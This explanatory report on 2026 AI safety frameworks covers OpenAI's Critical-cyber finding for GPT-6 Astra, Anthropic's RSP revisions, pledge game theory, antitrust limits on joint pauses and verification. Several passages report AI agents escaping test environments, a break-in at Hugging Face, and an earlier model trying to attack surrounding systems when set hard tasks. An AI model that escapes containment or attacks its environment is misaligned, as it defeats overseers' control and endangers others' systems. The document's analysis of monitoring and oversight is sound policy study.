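On 7 August the company announced a separate problem. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that after several days of testing it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold in either of two ways:

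- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that "we need a little longer to do this safely" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026).

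In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a "significant number" of smaller jobs. It had expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. If a monitor raised the most serious kind of alarm, staff were supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20%. Before the summer, OpenAI had monitored the training it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

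OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, though some news reports treated it as new that day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later dated the pause to the period after the Hugging Face incident.

The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, because in expert tests the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release.

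OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

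### What the framework required, and what OpenAI did

OpenAI's rule for a Critical cyber model was to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had published detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

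| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls |
| Protect a Critical model during development as well as at release | Isolated test systems, widened its monitoring and kept the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Judged on 1 September that it had done so, and restricted the strongest cyber abilities |
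| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical (an expectation) | Was still rewriting it on 18 August |
| Publish test results and the reasons for release | Published three posts before the launch and a system card with it |

OpenAI stopped short of halting development, but it can argue that it kept the promise. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and by the time it confirmed the finding on 1 September, its safeguards were in place. The promise also required OpenAI only to *specify* safeguards, not to finish building them, so a company could comply quite quickly by writing a list.

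That defence is weaker for the first weeks of August. Astra's abilities did not depend on when OpenAI finished assessing them. The framework also called for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI only forecast would become Critical. On 18 August the company was still defining some of its new security requirements, while parts of Astra's development continued. It had also expected to update the framework before reaching this point, but did not. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends on how strictly one reads "halt", a term that OpenAI itself interprets.

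The finding that the safeguards were sufficient rests mostly on OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have to get past other defences, such as the classifiers. OpenAI also recreated the kind of test behind the Hugging Face break-in, with tasks so hard that a model might try to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

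These are large improvements, but a model that behaves well in a simulated test may behave differently elsewhere. Monitoring is meant to catch such failures, partly by reading the model's reasoning. Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the system card documents a decline in how easily staff can monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI therefore released Astra with monitoring that was more widely applied but had become somewhat less reliable in one respect.

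### Why did OpenAI slow down?

Astra comes closer than any earlier case to showing that a pledge changed a release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced a finding under its own framework, and it later said that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release". But it never published the launch date it had planned before the announcement, so nobody outside the company can measure the delay. Astra launched 27 days after the announcement. The threshold could account for all of those days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched on 7 August, or for almost none of them if it had always planned to launch in early September.

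The pledge is also not the only possible explanation for OpenAI's actions. The Hugging Face incident better explains the two-week pause in training, which OpenAI began in response to it and applied to other models as well as Astra. Fortune (2026) also links the incident to the changes to Astra's launch. The incident was not the only escape, as OpenAI's test agents got out of their environments at least three times over three weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. After those escapes, OpenAI would have been reckless to carry on as before with a model that was better at hacking, whatever its framework required.

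The threshold explains the measures specific to Astra better than the incident does. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and announced new restrictions within a day. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and testing, only after reaching that conclusion. The slowdown of the largest run is harder to attribute to either the threshold or the incident, because OpenAI blamed both. That run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back would not in itself have delayed the September launch.

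By then the framework was more than a promise, because breaking it carried legal risk. No court or regulator could enforce it when OpenAI published it in April 2025, but since January 2026 California law has required large developers to publish frameworks and "comply with" them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices met Californian and European rules. OpenAI kept the older framework as the foundation of those practices and noted that some of them went beyond the law. It is therefore unclear whether the instruction to halt was legally binding in August, but OpenAI's lawyers would still have had good reason to take it seriously.

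According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A second break-in that August could have made such a bill much more likely.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Customers would hesitate to give an AI agent access to their systems if OpenAI couldn't control the agent in its own laboratory. Announcing that a model may be too good at hacking is also useful publicity, but publicity alone would not have required the company to stop training runs or use so much computing power for monitoring. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

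Most of the experts quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed the pause. John Strand, who owns a security firm, was glad of it but said the AI companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards for more than a year without adopting enough of their own. Another security executive, Nick Mo, argued that criminals already had similar abilities from open-weight models, so restrictions would mostly hinder legitimate customers.

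Most plausibly, the incident caused the training pause, and the framework turned a general worry about Astra into specific controls with a date attached. The framework probably also delayed the launch somewhat. It is more doubtful that the framework was needed to restrict who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities, because Anthropic had already imposed tighter restrictions on one of its own models without such a rule.

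### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use of the model. It said it hoped eventually to release models of similar ability with better safeguards.

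This was more restrictive than OpenAI's later rollout of Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the two, but Astra's early users got access only days before everyone else, while most customers had no expected date for access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's policy did not require any of this. Its 2025 version had no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed cyber operations as a subject for further study, and Anthropic promised only to consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing models with cyber capabilities in phases. According to the model's system card, the decision to withhold it from general release did not come from the policy's requirements.

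The company therefore made a separate judgement, which it could have made without any framework. The policy may still have helped indirectly, since it committed Anthropic to testing models for cyber abilities and already listed restricted access as an option. But it had no rule requiring Anthropic to restrict the model, so the company could have sold it to everyone without breaking the policy.

Anthropic could also have restricted access to the model out of self-interest. It would have suffered badly if criminals had used the model in a major attack, and the announcement advertised the model's abilities to the large companies most likely to pay for it. But the company gave up sales to ordinary customers. A few unauthorised people reportedly used the model despite the restriction.

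Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its best model, although no threshold required it to. This makes it harder to credit frameworks with later restrictions, because a company that restricts a model after crossing a threshold might have done so anyway. The threshold does make the decision easier to check. Anyone could compare OpenAI's handling of Astra with a framework from 2025, whereas Anthropic could have chosen different terms for Mythos Preview and explained them however it liked.

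### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Companies also set thresholds for AI that speeds up the development of better AI, because new dangers could then appear faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic's 2025 policy had two such thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

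Anthropic also found these thresholds difficult to test. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, a modest but visible change in what came with a release.

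Anthropic rewrote the policy that February and described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers thought this might mean researchers getting twice as much done. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant AI capabilities overall advancing twice as fast. This is a higher bar, because researchers can double their output without doubling the pace of progress.

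In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, which applies to a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. It based this statement on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated, using internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

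The policy partly explains the disclosure, because it defined the threshold. But Anthropic made the statement in a document for investors shortly before it sold shares to the public, and companies can face legal claims for misleading investors about something important. METR's estimate had also made it more awkward for Anthropic to say nothing. Any of these three factors could have prompted the statement, and all probably contributed.

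By early December, no training pause or postponed release had publicly resulted from it. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the filing. The 2025 policy was much stricter about the higher research threshold, requiring at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, before Anthropic trained or released a model at that level. But in February 2026 the company removed its promise to pause if it could not meet such requirements.

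The requirements that remained were mainly about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report. The April revision also clarified that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

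## Competition, and why companies weaken their pledges

A company that keeps a safety pledge can lose customers and investors to a rival that made no pledge or broke one. In February 2026, Anthropic gave roughly this reason for removing its promise to pause. Whether a company keeps its pledge under this pressure depends partly on what it would lose by breaking the pledge and partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

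### A game with two companies

The numbers in this game are invented for illustration. Two AI companies have each pledged to hold back a risky model, and each must decide whether to keep its pledge before it knows what the other will do. If both hold back, each gains 3. If one releases alone, it gains 4 and the other loses 2. If both release, each gains 1. A company that breaks its pledge also loses an amount, p, in trust, staff or customers. The table gives one company's result.

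| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds back | 3 | −2 |
| Company releases | 4 − p | 1 − p |

If the rival holds back, a company does better by also holding back when 3 > 4 − p, which means p > 1. If the rival releases, the company does better by holding back only when −2 > 1 − p, which means p > 3.

When p is below 1, each company does better by releasing, no matter what the other does, although both would gain more if neither released. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies. When p is above 3, each company keeps its pledge regardless of what the other does.

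With p = 2, a company keeps its pledge only while its rival does. If each company expects the other to hold back, both do, and each gains 3. If each expects the other to release, both release, and each ends up with −1, which is worse than the 1 each would have had if neither had made a pledge.

Trust therefore matters a great deal when p = 2. Suppose a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 3q − 2(1 − q) on average, and releasing is worth 2q − (1 − q), so holding back is worth more only if q is above one half. A false rumour that a rival is about to launch could push q below that level and end both pledges.

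### The model by Han and colleagues

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a more elaborate version of this problem, in which two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize, such as control of a market. At each step, a developer either takes precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. Skipping them risks a disaster that would wipe out everything the developer has gained. The paper simulates a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy does best.

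In the model's main example, careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless developers reach the prize sooner, so it is worth 1.5 times as much per step, but they keep it only if they avoid disaster. They do better than two careful developers when the risk of disaster is below one third, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so without sanctions carelessness spreads even when the risk is much higher, up to about 78%. When the risk is between one third and about 78%, most developers are careless, even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

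Han and colleagues then let developers make a pact before each race. Both developers have to agree to it. If one agrees and then skips precautions, the other developer or an outside body, such as the European Union, can punish it by slowing it down. Nobody can punish a developer that refused the pact.

These pacts made careful development more common than punishment alone did in the range where it needed support. They also avoided discouraging risks that were low enough to be worthwhile, which happened when developers could be punished without having promised anything. Over part of the middle range, the most successful developers were careful with partners who had also committed, careless with everyone else, and willing to punish those who broke their commitments.

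The result depends on how well punishment works. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. The pacts work well when the punisher loses only 0.3 of its own speed, but some developers begin to make promises and break them when the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat.

The pacts in the model are voluntary to join but binding afterwards, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them with legal contracts. AI companies' pledges have mostly lacked comparable enforcement, and no rival can halve the speed of a company that breaks its safety framework. Han and colleagues also assume that others notice cheating, and they count a disaster as a loss only to the careless developer. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race, carelessness would stop being worthwhile at a risk below one third.

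The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, partly funded this research.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing a model's development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, trace how an exception for competitors grew in later versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A much broader exception in the second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. This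 exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be unconditional.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic promised to delay development or release in only two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. Such a model could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

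| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level, or close to it, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does |
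| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a situation that the policy does not cover, and in which a developer would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. The other rows resemble the game with p = 2, since Anthropic promises to hold back if its rivals cannot release or choose not to. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about *every* close competitor, so a single careless one would free it from the promise.

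The old policy, with its footnote, and the new one both allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals are careless. They differ most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. The pause used to apply unless Anthropic could point to a careless rival, but now it applies only if Anthropic can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so this shift in the burden of proof could change the outcome in many cases.

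These situations no longer look remote. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for faster AI research, based on models it expected to build. It had written that threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model.

### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. One was that it had found its thresholds too ambiguous. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to show governments and other developers. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, as the biology tests had shown. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but it could not make a strong case that others should do the same while it was unsure.

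Governments had also acted slowly. Anthropic wrote that policy had moved towards economic growth and competitiveness, and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

Finally, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic had implemented ASL-3, the standard it first applied to Claude Opus 4, at reasonable cost. But it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from the highest-priority operations of the most capable attackers. RAND judged this level of security "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

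The difficulty of the safeguards is the strongest of these reasons. If a company cannot meet a requirement by spending more money, a promise to wait until the requirement is met could mean stopping indefinitely while competitors continue. Few companies would keep such a demanding promise, and Downs and colleagues' work on treaties suggests that few would make it if they expected to be held to it.

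Ambiguity is a weaker reason for dropping a pause. Anthropic's 2025 rule was to add safeguards when in doubt, and it worked reasonably well for Opus 4. The ambiguity did make it harder to persuade others, but that matters only if Anthropic's restraint depends on theirs.

Anthropic also feared that if it paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so its decision to weaken its promise was based on what it expected rivals to do.

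### Was the change justified?

Critics can argue that Anthropic removed the pledge in the situation where it would have been most useful. If a leading company stopped work on a valuable model, governments and rivals would have good reason to believe that the danger was real. Williams and Freund think such a pause could have prompted others to act. If the company instead reported that the risk was unacceptably high but released the model anyway, the warning would be much easier to ignore. The old promise also gave the company a reason to avoid careless release, because it would have had to break its word in public.

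Anthropic could also have kept more of its pledge. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level. Neither measure depends on what rivals do. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that came with it.

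The best defence of the change is that Anthropic probably would not have paused. The company could have used its exception for competitors, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the existing risk. The old rules also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that might trigger a very expensive pause. A company that says openly what it will and won't do gives the public better information than one with a strict rule it expects to avoid.

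Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it added some duties. Its regular risk reports must also cover internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. If it goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably, though they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

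Much of this dispute depends on whether rivals would follow a company that stopped first, and there is little evidence either way. The closest case is OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August 2026. Anthropic did not follow at once. That month it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But within weeks its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's example may have made that easier.

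Six weeks after Anthropic removed the promise, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, although its policy did not require this. Removing the promise therefore did not immediately lead to careless releases. The removal is better evidence that competition affects what companies promise than that competition affected any particular release.

### Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

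OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted by AiNews). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of others.

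OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's version 3.0. OpenAI's rules apply until a rival releases something dangerous, and OpenAI would have to explain itself if it relaxed them. But the condition about overall risk may be easy to meet, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a company can argue that a second adds little risk. If every developer has a similar clause, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all.

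With Astra, OpenAI instead tightened its controls while rivals continued. Within the game, the Hugging Face break-in can explain this. It had probably made another careless step more damaging to OpenAI, so p was higher for OpenAI than for its competitors.

OpenAI then began to revise the whole framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document dated from December 2023 and that the company no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and release, but did not mention the clause about rivals. This revision seems to have begun because the old rules had missed a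 danger, so not every rewrite should be treated as a retreat under competitive pressure.

Google DeepMind and Meta have both expanded their frameworks while weakening their promises to pause. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt some protections only if other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, published the same month, called for Meta to stop developing a model that reached the framework's highest level of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with adding rules on manipulation, on models that pursue unintended goals, and on models used inside the company. It credits Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks, but lists both companies among those that have backed away from promises to pause.

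Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Competition may not explain all of these changes. California law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer softer wording. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because it addresses its legal obligations in a separate document.

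### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, and considered evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C− for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

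The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make the promise depend on competitors. The reviewers complained that the companies were changing their standards and said this had undermined safety frameworks generally.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI. Its panel included Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute published only their average grades. The grades are therefore best read as the judgement of well-informed people who were already worried about AI.

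The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare two versions of a framework. Anthropic has explained its own change at length. It is fair to say that OpenAI weakened its pledge, but not that it voided it, because its rule to halt work on a Critical model was still in place when it tested Astra. The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta, because the finding groups the four companies together, with no detail on how far each had retreated.

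Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it does not affect the finding about pauses, which concerned other companies. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and three of those four received failing grades, so some of the low marks may result from not replying as well as from poor practice. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. His evidence was the growing number of replies, which shows that companies care about their grades but not that they have changed a release.

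Bans on military use give some idea of how long a pledge can last. In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024. By 2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans and were seeking defence partnerships, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These bans were unilateral and involved no difficult tests, so the companies cannot blame ambiguous thresholds for abandoning them. Gaining a large new customer may be reason enough for a company to drop a promise that was easy to make.

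### Offers to slow down together

Companies that will not hold back alone can promise to hold back if others do. Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026, in an essay on AI that could design its own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

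In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios reports that the signers blamed "intense competitive pressure" for their companies' inability to slow down alone, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. The signers wanted a pause to be possible later but were not asking for an immediate one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

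Company leaders went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, publicly agreed the same day.

An offer like this fits a company for which p lies between 1 and 3, since it would rather hold back if its rivals do. But a company with p below 1 could make the same offer in the hope that its rivals would stop and leave it the market. We cannot tell the two apart from their statements alone. It would be better evidence of willingness to hold back if a company delayed something valuable while its rivals could still be watched.

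### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the leaders' statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They object to competitors agreeing to restrain themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

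Felstead had described this danger in June. US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause could look like one, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding on price would endanger the public. A company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused.

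Felstead adds that a court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently. But a company's lawyers may still advise against years of litigation to find out.

A unilateral pause carries little of this legal risk because it involves no agreement, but it is also the kind of pledge that companies most easily abandon under competitive pressure. Terms such as firm commitments, duties to notify one another and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause trustworthy, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. It is much less clear whether the public statements of 12 September amount to an agreement, since executives who endorse the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything.

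Amodei had expected some of this. In the September essay he asked the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, which would require it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. The two positions are compatible on sharing test results or reporting incidents, but they conflict on a joint delay, which a waiver for conversations might not cover.

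Political support for a waiver looked weak. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could use the waiver to stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Later that month, several of the companies signed an accord with the White House that deals with controls and audits but not with the pace of development.

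Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could also issue new guidance on how they would treat safety agreements. Guidance would help less than a law, because it would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

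### How signers could verify one another

A conditional pledge is safer to sign than a unilateral one, but it requires more trust. In the game with p = 2, a company with a conditional pledge loses those 2 points only if it releases while its rival holds back. If both release, it now gets 1 instead of −1. Holding back is still worth 3q − 2(1 − q), but releasing is now worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better only if the company thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, up from 50%.

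Companies often don't have to decide on a public release at the same moment. One can wait until its rival launches and then follow, losing only the time it takes to catch up. A promise not to train a model needs inspection far more than a promise not to release one, because a rival could secretly train a stronger model for months.

Secrecy also lowers the expected penalty for cheating. If others discover only 40% of breaches, a penalty of 2 averages out to 0.8 per breach, less than the 1 a company gains by breaking a promise its rival keeps. With these numbers, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all breaches for the average penalty to exceed that gain.

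Felstead summarises one way to organise this, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers examine each leading model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Companies would not have to share secrets with one another, and Felstead considers this version easier to defend in court than a direct agreement. The legal risk would remain, because one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

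Anthropic has set its own demanding conditions for a pause. It wants well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others have stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), these include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators might notice a hidden training run that would not appear in any published report.

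OpenAI has concentrated on what companies should measure. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI said shared rules were needed so that cautious companies did not fall behind. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, the company had stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost".

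OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. To compare scores fairly, companies would have to test their models on the same text, keep that text out of training, and correct for differences in how the models divide text into pieces. They would probably need a neutral tester to keep the text secret. Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's safeguards or what it can do once it has tools.

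OpenAI did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

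## Outside checks: audits, sanctions and laws built on pledges

In the 1980s, as public trust in the US chemical industry collapsed, its main trade association wrote a code of conduct and let each company report on its own progress. Factories already had to disclose their toxic emissions, so researchers could measure the code's effect on pollution, which is rarely possible with AI pledges. The industry later added outside inspection, so the case also gives some idea of what outside checks add to a pledge.

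### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody.

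In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the emissions of members and non-members. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. About 130 of the companies took part in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

Some chemicals do far more harm than others, so the researchers gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill required emergency action. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

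Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test found that the programme had helped.

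The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before, so a simple difference-in-differences estimate would be negative for Responsible Care. That estimate may understate the programme's effect. King and Lenox suggest that the programme could have turned campaigners' and regulators' attention towards companies outside it, the kind of spillover Matisoff warned about. Members may also have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully.

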